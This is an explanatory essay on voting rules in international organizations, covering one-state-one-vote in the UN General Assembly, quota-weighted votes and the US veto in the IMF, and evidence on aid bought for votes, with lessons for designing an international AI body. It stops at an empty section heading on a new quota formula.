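# Equal, population-weighted and stake-weighted voting in international organizations, and the choice for an international AI body

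## What a voting rule in an international organization settles

States set up an international organization by treaty to act together, and its voting rule determines when the members' votes become a decision of the organization. These rules differ widely. In the General Assembly of the United Nations (UN), Tuvalu, a Pacific island state of roughly ten thousand people, and India, with more than 1.4 billion, each have one vote. Both states also belong to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty. India has many times as many votes as Tuvalu in the IMF, because votes depend mostly on a member's quota, the sum it subscribes to the Fund.

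The same argument tends to recur over voting rules in international organizations. O'Neill and Peleg (2000), in *Reconciling Power and Equality*, describe rich states that ask for more power because they pay more, and poor states that answer with sovereign equality. The founders of an international body for artificial intelligence (AI) would face this argument too, along with claims to power from the few states that host most of the chips and data centres for the most capable models.

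### Equal standing and equal votes

Sovereign equality is the principle that states have equal legal standing whatever their size, wealth or power. The UN's founders wrote it into Article 2(1) of the Charter. The idea goes back to seventeenth- and eighteenth-century jurists, who reasoned that states are equal because they resemble persons, who are equal by nature.

The principle of sovereign equality does not by itself determine how many votes a state should have. Viola, Snidal and Zürn (2015), in *Sovereign (In)equality in the Evolution of the International System*, divide it into functional equality (every state governs itself and none may command another), legal equality (the same law binds all states, and courts treat like cases alike) and political equality (a say in common decisions). Political equality can mean one state, one vote, or only a right to take part, which is what the IMF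 offers its smallest members. A state that signs a treaty with unequal votes therefore keeps its equal legal standing, though many governments have refused to accept that legal and political equality can be separated so neatly. Traditional international law combined the two. Every state had an equal voice, and no state was bound without its consent, as Zamora (1980) explains in *Voting in International Economic Organizations*.

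### The parts of a voting rule

Membership comes first, since a state outside the organization has no vote. The African founders of the African Development Bank kept developed countries out to escape their influence. According to Zamora, this made it harder for the bank to raise private capital. In 1973 the bank set up a separate fund that developed countries could join, with 1,000 votes for the African members as a group and 1,000 for the developed countries as a group.

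A voting rule also settles how many votes each member has. Members may have one each, or the founders may weight votes by money, trade, population or something else. A member's share of all votes is its voting weight. The IMF calls this "voting power", but that term is better kept for a member's chance of changing an outcome, which can differ from its share. Many weighted organizations also give every member the same number of basic votes, whatever it contributes. If that number is fixed, basic votes shrink as a share of the total whenever subscriptions grow. The Asian Development Bank avoided this by setting basic votes at 20 per cent of the total.

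The threshold is the share of votes or members needed to pass a decision. "A majority" can mean different thresholds. If an organization has 100 members with one vote each, and 60 attend but 10 of them abstain, a majority of the votes cast is 26, while a majority of the membership is 51. The threshold also determines the blocking minority, which is the smallest group that can stop a decision. If a proposal needs 67 of 100 votes, any group of members with 34 votes can stop it, and so can a single member with 34 votes.

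Some organizations require separate groups of members to each approve a decision, which *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) calls cameralism. International commodity agreements, such as those for coffee or wheat, give exporting and importing countries the same total number of votes and weight the votes within each group. A few large exporters or importers can then block any decision, even if their share of all the votes is modest.

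Most organizations also have a smaller executive body, and a seat on it can give a state more influence than a vote in the full assembly. When Zamora wrote, the UN Conference on Trade and Development had 154 members with equal votes, but a board of 68 ran its daily business, and an informal agreement guaranteed seats to the largest states.

Last, a decision may bind the members or only advise them. States that expect to be outvoted care a great deal about this. Powerful states foresaw that they would often be in the minority in the General Assembly, so they made sure its resolutions would generally not be binding. Many organizations also vary the voting threshold by subject, setting a low one for procedure and a high one for money or amendments to the founding treaty.

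### Decision costs and exploitation

Requiring unanimity protects states from harmful plans, but it also makes beneficial ones harder to pass. Suppose a plan would benefit the first of three states by 6 and the second by 1, but harm the third by 2. The total gain is 5, and a majority would pass it. Under unanimity, the third state would refuse unless it was paid at least 2, and the second might hold out for a payment too, even though it gains anyway. Now suppose a plan would benefit two of the states by 1 each but harm the third by 5. A majority would pass this plan too, despite the total loss of 3, and only unanimity would stop it.

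Posner and Sykes build their account on this trade-off. In a passage quoted in Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), they observe that a higher threshold raises decision costs, because more states must agree, and lowers "exploitation costs", because the majority can override fewer states. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock had earlier applied the same approach to individuals choosing a constitution, in *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). If *k* of *n* members must agree, let D(*k*) be the expected cost of reaching decisions and E(*k*) a member's expected loss from decisions it opposed. As *k* rises, D rises and E falls, reaching zero when *k* = *n*, because any member can then block a decision it opposes. The best threshold minimizes D(*k*) + E(*k*).

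Posner and Sykes expect states with similar interests to accept low voting thresholds, because they have little to fear from each other, and a mixed group of rich and poor states to insist on higher ones. Weighted votes lower the risk of being outvoted for heavily weighted members and raise it for the rest, even if the threshold stays the same. Posner and Sykes find all the existing systems unsatisfactory, and blame this more on the intellectual difficulty of designing a voting rule than on the selfishness of great powers. They think that quadratic voting, in which a member pays for extra votes at a price that rises with the square of their number, could solve the problem in theory, but they do not expect states to adopt it soon.

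The trade-off doesn't account for whether states comply after the vote. Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, pay more attention to compliance, which matters because international organizations can seldom force a state to comply. Under unanimity, members mostly comply because they have agreed only to decisions they are willing to keep. A state that loses a majority vote has more reason to defy the result, although it may comply in the hope of winning next time. Small members of an organization with weighted voting have little such hope, but large members can make up for this with threats and side payments if they have the means.

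### Outside options

An outside option is what a state can get by staying out of an organization or leaving it. Outside options affect which voting rule states agree on. Viola and colleagues point out that states with more resources and less need for cooperation have more bargaining power over the terms, whatever their formal standing. When bauxite producers founded an association, Australia, the only developed country among them, wanted decisions to require unanimity, and the others agreed so that it would join.

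The UN negotiations on the law of the sea in the 1970s went much the same way on a larger scale. The developing countries, organized as the Group of 77, could win any majority vote and favoured deciding by majority. The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the members of the European Economic Community wanted consensus, and got it. They succeeded, according to *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* (Lockwood Payton, 2010), because they could refuse to join any agreement reached without their consent. A treaty on seabed mining would have been worth little to the majority if the states able to mine the seabed had stayed out.

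Outside options also limit exploitation once an organization is running. A member that can leave at once loses no more from a bad decision than it would lose by leaving. Founders seem to have understood this, as states want a way out more when they are less able to block decisions. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* reports exit clauses in 41 per cent of organizations that decide by unanimity, 57 per cent of those with majority voting and equal votes, and 77 per cent of those with weighted votes.

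But a right to leave protects a state only to the extent that it can do well outside the organization. When some members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade treaty, resisted new commitments in the 1990s, the major trading states used exit against weaker members. They withdrew from the treaty and founded the World Trade Organization (WTO), and any state that wanted to keep trading with them on GATT terms had to follow. The states that would fare worst outside an organization most need a high voting threshold to protect them, but they have the least leverage to obtain one.

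### From unanimity to weighted votes

Early diplomatic conferences decided by unanimity. In the nineteenth century, states created technical unions for matters such as post and telegraphs, and many of these decided by majority. Unanimity was impractical in these unions, their subjects were narrow, and their delegates were often technical experts, who accepted defeat in a vote more readily than diplomats did. Yet during the drafting of the League of Nations Covenant after the First World War, the British delegate Lord Robert Cecil still maintained that international decisions "must by the nature of things be unanimous".

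Weighted voting is also older than its best-known examples. Lockwood Payton treats the conferences of 1944–45 as the break with equal votes, but Zamora finds that the Rhine navigation commission, established in 1804, used weighted votes to choose a chief inspector. The International Institute of Agriculture later let each state choose its level of contribution, which determined its number of votes. After 1918 weighted voting spread through the commodity organizations, where exports and imports were an obvious basis for the weights. The League, meanwhile, formally kept unanimity for important questions but increasingly avoided it in practice.

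The founders of the postwar order then chose different voting rules for different bodies. At Bretton Woods in 1944, they tied votes in the IMF and the World Bank largely to economic strength. At San Francisco in 1945, they gave each state one vote in the General Assembly, a concession that helped bring in the smaller states. They also gave five named powers a veto in the Security Council, which allows any one of them to stop a decision alone. Both arrangements have had opponents ever since. In the 1970s, the developing countries failed to win equal votes in a new UN fund for agricultural development, and declared that they would keep fighting for equal votes everywhere.

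Blake and Payton looked for the original voting rule of every intergovernmental organization founded between 1944 and 2005, and found clear information for 266, about 80 per cent of the total. In what it calls a rough research note, Forethought rounds their table to about 45 per cent majority voting with equal votes, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted voting. The weighted share may be somewhat too high, because information was easier to find for economic organizations and for those with a major power among the founders, and both kinds use weighted voting more often. The table also counts each organization once, by the usual rule of its highest body, so a regional fisheries commission counts as much as the IMF.

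In Blake and Payton's statistical model, being a bank or fund raises the predicted probability of weighted voting by 76 percentage points, and being a commodity organization raises it by 30. A security mandate raises the probability of unanimity by 48 points. Unanimity is less likely in larger organizations. For an organization with none of these features, its probability is about one half with five founding members, about a quarter with fifteen, and close to zero with more than forty. An AI body with a security mandate and nearly universal membership would have one feature that makes unanimity more likely and another that makes it less likely.

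### Decisions without a vote

In many organizations, members rarely vote and instead decide by consensus, which usually means that no member objects formally enough to stop the decision. Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, coded 219 organizations and found that consensus was the main procedure in 27.2 per cent of those founded between 1945 and 1989, and in 60 per cent of those founded between 1990 and 2012. Blake and Payton counted consensus as unanimity, so their 35 per cent includes some organizations that decide by consensus. Consensus can require less than unanimity. Under the statute of the International Renewable Energy Agency, for instance, members can reach consensus even if two of them object.

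Lockwood Payton argues that formal votes still matter because states bargain in "the shadow of the vote". Members can count the likely votes in advance, and a state that knows it would lose has little reason to force a ballot. This is close to official doctrine at the IMF, where the chair of the Executive Board sums up the "sense of the meeting", meaning a position whose supporters have enough votes to carry it. At the Inter-American Development Bank, where formal votes are also uncommon, some loan proposals have failed because they lacked the votes to pass.

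The same reasoning explains which states ask for consensus. Developing countries have no hope of getting votes weighted in their own favour. Among the other options, they should, in Lockwood Payton's account, prefer majority voting with equal votes, then consensus, then votes weighted towards rich states. Rich states should rank the three in reverse. Consensus is both groups' second choice, and the side that expects to lose under the formal rule pushes for it.

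Consensus decisions depend on more than the votes each state could cast. Developing countries held most of the votes in GATT, and when a group of them and some middle powers blocked consensus on starting the Uruguay Round of trade talks, the United States, the European Community and Japan changed the agenda instead of calling a vote they would probably have lost. The voting rule thus affected the agenda, but the legal scholar Richard Steinberg, whose study of GATT and the WTO Gould discusses, found that the bargains themselves favoured powerful states. He called the process "invisible weighted voting". The most likely reason is that powerful states had better outside options. At the IMF, votes and outside options favour the same states, so consensus should produce roughly the same result as a vote. In the trade system they favour different states, so a count of votes is a poorer guide to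 the result.

Gould doubts that a single decision rule underlies consensus, and attributes its rise partly to secrecy, because citizens find it harder to learn what their government agreed to when no vote is recorded. Researchers have the same difficulty, which is one reason the evidence for bargaining in the shadow of the vote relies heavily on particular cases.

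## One state, one vote

The UN General Assembly is the best-known body in which all states have equal votes. The United Nations Charter sets out the principle of sovereign equality in Article 2(1) and gives each member one vote in Article 18. There are 193 members, so each holds about 0.5 per cent of the votes.

### What the Assembly can decide

Under Article 18, "important questions" need a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. These include recommendations on peace and security, the budget, the admission, suspension and expulsion of members, and elections to the Security Council's non-permanent seats. Other questions, including whether to add a category to the two-thirds list, need a simple majority of the members present and voting.

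Members that abstain do not count as voting. In December 1985 the Assembly voted on how to divide the UN's expenses among its members. The official record, the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (1985), lists 109 votes in favour, 15 against and 27 abstentions, out of 159 members. Only 124 members counted as voting, so a two-thirds majority was 83 votes, barely more than half of the membership.

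Most of the Assembly's decisions, including its resolutions on AI, are recommendations. It can discuss almost any international question and recommend action to the members or to the Security Council, but it can't make recommendations on a dispute that the Council is handling unless the Council asks it to. Its binding decisions mostly concern the UN's own affairs, such as who joins, who sits on its other councils and what procedure the Assembly follows.

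The budget is the main binding decision that costs members money. Under Article 17, the Assembly approves it and sets each member's contribution. A member loses its vote if its unpaid contributions reach the amount due for the previous two years, unless the Assembly accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control. A majority of small states can therefore commit the large contributors to spending they oppose, but it cannot oblige them to change their laws or policies.

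### Votes and population

If all 193 members vote, a two-thirds majority takes 129 votes, and 65 members can block it. The table compares votes with population for several groups of members. The national figures come from Worldometer's *Population by country*, which uses UN estimates for 2026. The world total of 8.3 billion comes from *All countries*, a table by INED, the French institute for demographic studies.

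| Group of members | Share of votes | Population | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 most populous | 3.6% | 4.24 billion | 51.1% |
| 129 least populous (enough for two thirds) | 66.8% | 727 million | 8.8% |
| 97 least populous (enough for a simple majority) | 50.3% | 285 million | 3.4% |
| 65 least populous (enough to block two thirds) | 33.7% | 78 million | 0.9% |
| 37 with fewer than a million people each | 19.2% | 12 million | 0.15% |

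The 129 least populous members could pass any resolution even if the other 64, with more than 90 per cent of the world's people, voted against it. India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together have more than half of the world's people and cast seven of the 193 votes. The 37 members with fewer than a million people each have about as many people in total as Haiti, but nearly a fifth of the votes.

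The table shows extreme cases that the rule permits, but it is a poor guide to how the Assembly usually divides. The 129 least populous members include Chile, Cuba, Israel, the Netherlands, Singapore and Somalia, which have little in common politically.

### The case for equal votes

The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel gave the classic argument for the equality of states in *The Law of Nations* (1758). In the excerpt published by the National Constitution Center, he begins with individuals, who are naturally free and independent and lived in a state of nature before civil societies existed. Since nations are made up of such people, Vattel concludes that sovereign states should be regarded as free persons living together in a state of nature. He argues that differences in strength do not affect their equality. "A dwarf is as much a man as a giant," he writes, as translated in Daniel Lee's *Vattel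 & Bodin* (2023), and a small republic is as sovereign as the most powerful kingdom.

Vattel had reason to care about small republics. The Switzerland of his time was a loose federation of small entities, some no bigger than a town, and according to Liberty Fund's *Vattel*, fear of foreign aggression helped hold it together. But his argument is about independence and legal standing, and does not by itself justify equal votes.

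One such reason is protection from domination. O'Neill and Peleg argue that states differ so much in wealth and population that, if votes were proportional to either, the larger and richer states could impose their will on the rest. Population figures support this argument, since the seven most populous of the 193 members would hold a majority if votes followed population. O'Neill and Peleg add that small states may seem negligible individually but are considerable as a group, and that a world body needs their participation to be legitimate.

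States that became independent after 1945 also objected to weighted votes in the Assembly because they looked to them like a larger version of a colonial device. In many colonies, small white minorities had kept political control through weighted voting systems known as "fancy franchises". Some international lawyers had also held that equality could be the rule only among states with common standards of civilization, which gave former colonies another reason to insist on unconditional equality.

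Equal votes were useful to these states as well. The UN grew from 51 founding members to 126 by 1969, and most of the new members were former colonies. The Assembly they joined had identified 74 non-self-governing territories in 1946, and it went on to pass resolutions pressing the colonial powers for timetables for independence. *The General Assembly*, a book chapter that argues for replacing equal votes with weighted ones, still credits these resolutions with strengthening independence movements.

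Support for the rule has also depended on who was winning under it. In the UN's first decade, equal votes gave a working majority to the United States and its allies in Europe and Latin America, and the Soviet Union felt isolated. American complaints about the rule grew after decolonization changed the majority.

### Objections to equal votes

The most obvious objection to giving each state one vote is that it gives people unequal votes. If a state's vote is divided among its inhabitants, a citizen of Tuvalu has about 158,000 times the share of a citizen of India. This is especially awkward for Vattel's argument, because he derived the equality of states from the equality of persons. Defenders of the rule can reply that a vote in the Assembly protects a political community and was never meant to count individuals, but that claim needs its own philosophical defence. The rule also rewards division,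 and states that merge lose a vote. Czechoslovakia had one vote, and after it split in 1993 its two successors had one each.

Payers also object that members who contribute very little can decide how the money is spent. On the UN's scale of contributions for 2019–2021, the 129 members that paid least contributed 1.633 per cent of the regular budget between them, according to *The General Assembly*. That was less than Spain's share, and the United States paid 22 per cent, yet those 129 members had enough votes to pass a budget. The lowest contribution fell from 0.04 per cent of the budget in 1946 to 0.001 per cent by the 1990s, so the poorest members can now vote for new spending at almost no cost to themselves. O'Neill and Peleg accept that, in fairness, payers have a claim to more say over what they fund. But contributions largely follow national income, so a small payment can burden a poor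 state as much as a large one burdens a rich state.

Powerful states can also ignore the results. The Assembly had adopted more than 18,000 resolutions by 2018, and in the chapter's judgement the vast majority had no tangible effect. In the 1970s developing countries used their majority to call for a "New International Economic Order", but the leaders of the IMF and the World Bank largely disregarded it. The larger economies worked through those two institutions instead, because they had more votes there. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state signed it.

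The Assembly's record is better where states could adopt its recommendations over time. In 1948, 48 of the 58 members voted for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which was not binding but led to binding treaties. The great powers had accepted equal votes in an Assembly whose resolutions would mostly not bind them, and compute-rich states would probably want the same arrangement in an AI body.

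### The Kassebaum Amendment

The budget was the exception to that bargain, and in the 1980s the United States, the largest contributor, tried to change the rule. It paid 25 per cent of the UN's regular budget and was often in the minority. *U.S. Leverage at the U.N.*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank critical of the UN, cites reports to Congress in which other members agreed with the United States in an average of 25.5 per cent of Assembly votes in 1983, and 18.6 per cent by 1987. The Los Angeles Times (1986) wrote that the main contributors were "easily outvoted" on the budget.

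In 1985 Congress passed an amendment by Senator Nancy Kassebaum and Representative Gerald Solomon. The Heritage Foundation's *The Legal Case for Cutting U.S. Funding for the United Nations* quotes its main provision, which limited American payments to 20 per cent of the annual budget of the UN and of each specialized agency. The limit would apply from the 1987 fiscal year until members had votes on budgetary matters in proportion to their contributions. This meant cutting the American contribution to the UN's regular budget by a fifth.

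Critics doubted that the problem was so serious. The Christian Science Monitor's *Enhancing UN performance*, published in October 1985, pointed out that the current budget was only 1.5 per cent higher than the previous one, and that votes from developing countries had carried a recent decision to reverse the growth of UN salaries. On this evidence, the majority under equal voting did not always vote to spend other members' money. The newspaper also warned that America's allies and the Soviet Union would probably have to cover the shortfall.

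Weighted voting would also have required an amendment to the Charter. Under Article 108, two thirds of the members must vote to adopt an amendment, and two thirds, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must ratify it. The states that would have lost voting weight held far more than the third of the votes needed to block such an amendment.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials Cheer Adoption of Fiscal Reform by United Nations*, Kassebaum indicated that she would settle for a budget committee strongly influenced by the big donors. In December 1986 the Assembly agreed that its Committee for Programme and Coordination, a 21-member body that routinely included the United States, should decide budgetary questions by consensus. Article 18 did not change, and the Assembly could still legally vote for a larger budget. When a reporter asked what would stop it,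 the American ambassador, Vernon Walters, cited a political agreement, which he called "a two-way veto". He said that if the two sides could not reach consensus, they would be back where they had started.

The United States thus gained a means of blocking the budget without gaining any votes. Its leverage came from being able to pay less while remaining a member. The Charter's penalty for non-payment is slow to take effect. If contributions are constant, a member that withholds a fifth of its contribution every year loses its vote only after ten years, when its arrears equal two years' contributions. But consensus gave the other 20 members of the committee the same blocking power, so the United States could restrain spending more easily than direct it. How much the reform restrained spending is uncertain, since spending growth had already slowed before it.

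### Aid for votes

A state with little money or military strength still has a vote, and richer states may be willing to pay for it. The best-known evidence is Kuziemko and Werker's *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006). Ten of the Council's fifteen members serve two-year terms and cannot serve two in a row, so Kuziemko and Werker compared the aid a developing country received during its term with the aid it received at other times. They used data on American aid from 1946 to 2001 and UN aid from 1960 to 2001, and adjusted for worldwide yearly changes and regional trends.

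In their model, membership raises American aid by 59 per cent (a coefficient of 0.466 on the logarithm of aid). UN aid rose by 8 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Kuziemko and Werker also sorted years by the number of *New York Times* articles that mentioned the Security Council. Members received essentially no extra aid in the quietest third of years, but in the busiest third American aid rose by almost 170 per cent and UN aid by about 53 per cent. A typical member could expect an extra $16 million a year from the United States, and $45 million in a busy year.

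A country campaigns for its seat years in advance and can hardly know whether a crisis will fall within its term. This makes it less likely that the country's growing prominence explains both the seat and the aid. American aid also rose in the year of election and fell back soon after the term ended, which suggests that the seat caused the increase. The size of the effect is less certain, because many countries received no American aid in a given year and zeros are a problem for estimates that use logarithms. When Kuziemko and Werker left those cases out, the increase in busy years fell to about 40 per cent.

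None of this proves that aid changed any votes. Kuziemko and Werker acknowledge that nobody can observe how a country would have voted without the money, and most Council resolutions pass unanimously. Donors might also be rewarding a member's prominence. The Journal of Politics Blog's *Governments use international organizations to hide contentious foreign policies* later narrowed the finding, reporting extra bilateral aid only for American allies. It suggests that the United States may reach less friendly members through the World Bank and the IMF. Giving aid can also help a state win a seat; in *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025), states that gave more aid were more likely to be elected.

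The UN Security Council provides little evidence about very small states. Regional powers such as Brazil and Japan serve on it far more often than minor ones, and none of the small Pacific island states had served by 2001. The International Whaling Commission is more useful for this purpose because any state can join for a modest fee, each member has one vote, and nobody has a veto. Under the whaling convention of 1946, changes to the rules on catches need three quarters of the votes cast, and a member can exempt itself from a change by formally objecting to it. In 1982 the commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. Japan has opposed the moratorium, and the United States, Britain and France have supported it.

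In *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations*, Dippel (2015) used this stable division among donors to study votes cast between 1991 and 2006. He counted a country as voting with the pro-whaling bloc in any year it agreed with Japan on more than 75 per cent of proposals. He then checked whether aid from Japan and aid from the other three donors moved in opposite directions when a country changed sides, because a general improvement in the country's foreign relations should have raised aid from all four.

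The evidence that Japan rewarded votes is stronger than the evidence that anti-whaling donors punished them. Japanese aid did not rise before a country joined the bloc, but it was about $9 per inhabitant higher one year after, and $18 higher from the second year on. Aid from the three anti-whaling donors fell, but it had already been falling for three or four years, and in the full sample Dippel could not distinguish punishment from the earlier decline. Countries losing Western aid may have been more willing to side with Japan.

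Five small island states had the most influence on the estimate for Japan: Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Grenada, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Saint Lucia. At Dominica's present population of about 66,000, $18 per inhabitant comes to roughly $1.2 million a year, a small sum for Japan, and Dominica's vote counts for as much as Brazil's. But small states did not all side with Japan. Belize and Panama moved from the pro-whaling to the anti-whaling side, and rich countries without whaling industries, including landlocked Luxembourg, joined to vote against Japan.

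By 2005 Japan's bloc included 25 aid recipients, about 65 per cent of those in the commission. In 2006 Japan won a simple majority for a declaration criticizing the debate over whaling as unscientific, but it never came close to the three-quarters majority it needed to end the moratorium.

Dippel also models why a state's vote is cheaper to buy when its public is indifferent. Suppose a government gains V by voting as its public wishes and loses V by voting the other way. Taking part costs it c, which is less than V, and rival donors would withdraw aid worth y. A donor can then recruit a government with an indifferent public for c + y, but must pay 2V + y to win over one whose public is opposed. Mongolia and Mali, both landlocked and with no traditional involvement in the commission, joined Japan's bloc. An AI body with equal votes would be most exposed to such offers on questions that few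 citizens of member states follow, such as technical rules for large data centres, and least exposed where small states have strong interests of their own.

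## Votes by financial quota: the IMF and the World Bank

The IMF and the World Bank have weighted votes roughly by financial contribution since their founding at Bretton Woods, and the United States has the largest share of the votes in both. The US Congress tried to make the UN weight budget votes by contribution through the Kassebaum Amendment.

A member's IMF quota determines its votes. It also sets how much the member must pay in, guides how much it can borrow, and fixes its share of any special drawing rights (SDRs) the IMF issues (IMF 2026). The SDR, worth about $1.34, is a reserve asset that the IMF creates for its members and uses as its unit of account.

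### How an IMF member gets its votes

Every IMF member has the same number of basic votes, plus one vote for each SDR 100,000 of its quota. Under the Articles of Agreement, the IMF's founding treaty, basic votes make up 5.502 per cent of all votes, or 1,452 for each of the 191 members. Ethiopia, for example, has a quota of SDR 300.7 million and 4,459 votes (Yaregal, 2026, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*). Of these votes, 3,007 come from its quota and 1,452 are basic votes.

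| Member | Quota (SDR million) | Votes from quota | Basic votes | Total votes | Voting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nauru | 2.8 | 28 | 1,452 | 1,480 | 0.03% |
| Ethiopia | 300.7 | 3,007 | 1,452 | 4,459 | 0.09% |
| India | 13,114.4 | 131,144 | 1,452 | 132,596 | 2.63% |
| United States | 82,994.2 | 829,942 | 1,452 | 831,394 | 16.49% |
| All 191 members | about 476,400 | about 4.76 million | about 277,000 | about 5.04 million | 100% |

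Basic votes make up 98 per cent of Nauru's votes and less than 0.2 per cent of those of the United States. They raise Nauru's share of the total vote about fiftyfold and lower the US share from 17.42 per cent, its share of quotas, to 16.49 per cent. The United States still has 562 times as many votes as Nauru.

Until 2011 every member had 250 basic votes, a number the founders set in 1944. As quotas grew, basic votes fell from about 11 per cent of the total to about 2 per cent. A reform agreed in 2008 nearly tripled them and set them at a fixed share of the total, so they now increase as quotas grow.

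Each member of the General Assembly holds about 0.5 per cent of the votes. The United States and India both hold larger shares in the IMF, where India's is about five times as large and Nauru's is about an eighteenth as large. IMF votes are still not proportional to population. There is one vote for roughly every 8 people in Nauru, every 420 in the United States and every 11,000 in India.

### The 2008 quota formula

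The IMF has a formula that estimates what each member's share of quotas should be. Members agreed on the current version in 2008:

Calculated quota share = *K* × (0.50 *Y* + 0.30 *O* + 0.15 *V* + 0.05 *R*)^0.95

Each variable is the member's share of a world total:

- *Y* is a blend of two measures of gross domestic product (GDP), averaged over three years. GDP at market exchange rates counts for 60 per cent of the blend. GDP at purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries, counts for 40 per cent.
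- *O* is openness: a member's payments to and receipts from other countries for goods, services, income and transfers, averaged over five years.
- *V* is variability, meaning how far current receipts and net capital flows swing around their trend. It stands in for the likelihood that a member will need to borrow.
- *R* is official reserves, such as foreign currency and gold.

The constant *K* rescales the results so that they add up to 100 per cent.

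Suppose a member has 10 per cent of world GDP at market rates and 20 per cent at purchasing power parity. Its blended GDP share is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 per cent. If it also has 5 per cent of openness, 6 per cent of variability and 8 per cent of reserves, the sum inside the brackets is 7.0 + 1.5 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 9.8 per cent.

The formula then raises each member's sum to the power of 0.95, which narrows the differences between members. If one member's sum is 200 times another's, its calculated share is only about 153 times as large. This helps small economies a little, but far less than basic votes do.

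The variables can conflict because quotas serve several purposes. GDP and reserves indicate how much a member can lend, while variability indicates how much it may need to borrow. The choice of variables also predictably benefits certain members. GDP at market rates favours the United States, GDP at purchasing power parity favours China and India, and openness favours European states that trade heavily with their neighbours.

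### Why quotas drift from the formula

No rule requires actual quotas to match the formula. Governments bargained over the first quotas. Raymond Mikesell, the US Treasury economist who drafted the original formula in 1943, designed it to produce a ranking his superior had given him, with the United States first, followed by Britain, the Soviet Union and China.

The Articles require a general review of quotas at least every five years. A review can raise the total, redistribute shares, or do neither. Most increases have been shared out largely in proportion to existing quotas, with only part distributed by the formula. The Articles also forbid changing a member's quota without its consent, so in practice a member's share falls only when other members' quotas rise faster. Redistribution therefore usually depends on an agreement to increase total quotas.

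China produces about a sixth of the world's output at market exchange rates but has 6.4 per cent of quotas, roughly half of what the formula would give it. Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reform of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, found that past reviews made only minor adjustments to the formula, and the fifteenth review ended in 2020 without changing any quotas. An AI body that weighted votes by frontier compute would have the same difficulty keeping votes up to date, but sooner, since a few large data centres could change the ranking of members well within five years.

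### How the 85 per cent threshold gives one member a veto

Most IMF decisions, including those on loans, need a simple majority of the votes cast. Changes to quotas, new allocations of SDRs and amendments to the Articles need 85 per cent of all the votes that members hold, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Most amendments also need the approval of three fifths of the members.

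The other 190 members together have 83.51 per cent of the votes. If all of them supported an amendment and the United States did not, it would fail. No other member can block an amendment alone, since Japan, with the second-largest share, has only 6.1 per cent. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, the first five members of the BRICS group, have 14.1 per cent between them, slightly too little to block an amendment. With Indonesia, which joined the group in 2025, they have 15.1 per cent and could block one.

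In 1978, when the American share was falling, members raised the threshold for amendments from its original 80 per cent to 85 per cent, which preserved the American veto. Under the present rule for basic votes, the United States would lose its veto if its share of quotas fell from 17.4 per cent to about 15.8 per cent. In recent years the IMF's calculations under the 2008 formula have put the American share below that level. Applying the formula in full would therefore end the veto, but would require American agreement.

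The United States has no veto over loans, but on decisions by simple majority its voting power, measured by the Banzhaf index, is greater than its share of the votes. It also usually has allies. The G7 countries together have 41 per cent of the votes and can form a majority with a few other European members.

### The quota increase that waited for Congress

The sixteenth review shows how the veto works in practice. In December 2023 the Board of Governors, on which every member has a governor, approved a 50 per cent increase in quotas, from about SDR 476 billion to SDR 715 billion. Every quota would grow by the same proportion, leaving voting weights unchanged. The Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the IMF and the World Bank, criticized the decision in its *Spring Meetings 2026 wrap up* (2026) for setting the formula aside. It pointed out that borrowing limits also depend on quotas, so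 members with small quotas lose out on borrowing as well as votes when a review leaves shares unchanged.

The governors approved the increase, but as the IMF's *16th General Review of Quotas* explains, no increase takes effect until members with at least 85 per cent of total quotas have consented in writing. Members other than the United States hold 82.58 per cent, so the United States can still block the increase by not consenting, even after voting for it. American law requires Congress to approve that consent.

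By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 per cent of quotas had consented to the quota increase, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent Under the 16th GRQ* (2025). American consent alone would have raised this to about 90 per cent. The original deadline was 15 November 2024, but the Executive Board, which runs the IMF's daily business, may extend it as often as it likes. In May 2026 the Board moved the deadline to 15 November 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026).

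The delay came even though the American administration asked Congress for the increase in two successive budgets. *The President's FY27 Budget Request and the International Financial Institutions* (Bretton Woods Committee, 2026) describes the later request. The administration paired the request with a cut in American commitments to the New Arrangements to Borrow, a standing credit line from members to the IMF. In June 2026 Representative French Hill tried to attach authority for the increase to the annual defence bill. His *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have allowed the United States to consent to a quota increase of SDR 41,497.1 million if Congress also appropriated the money. It would also have instructed American officials to oppose a greater weight for China's currency in the SDR unless the Treasury certified that China had met several conditions. A legislature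 with a veto over an international decision can use it to pursue unrelated aims.

Hill's amendment probably did not survive. The defence bill that the House passed that summer contained nothing related to financial services, according to America's Credit Unions' *House clears FY27 NDAA, government funding through Dec. 4*. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reported that on 14 October, a month before the deadline, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still working to secure approval from Congress. As of early December 2026, there were no reports that the United States had consented or that the increase had taken effect. Another extension is the most likely outcome, since the Board has granted one each time before.

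IMF quota reform has faced a long delay before. In December 2010, governors approved the fourteenth review, which would double quotas and move about 6 per cent of them towards emerging economies. In December 2015, the IMF (2015) was preparing another extension of the deadline for members' consent, which 21 had yet to give. Congress approved the American increase that month, and the reform took effect in January 2016, leaving the American veto intact.

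### The search for a new formula

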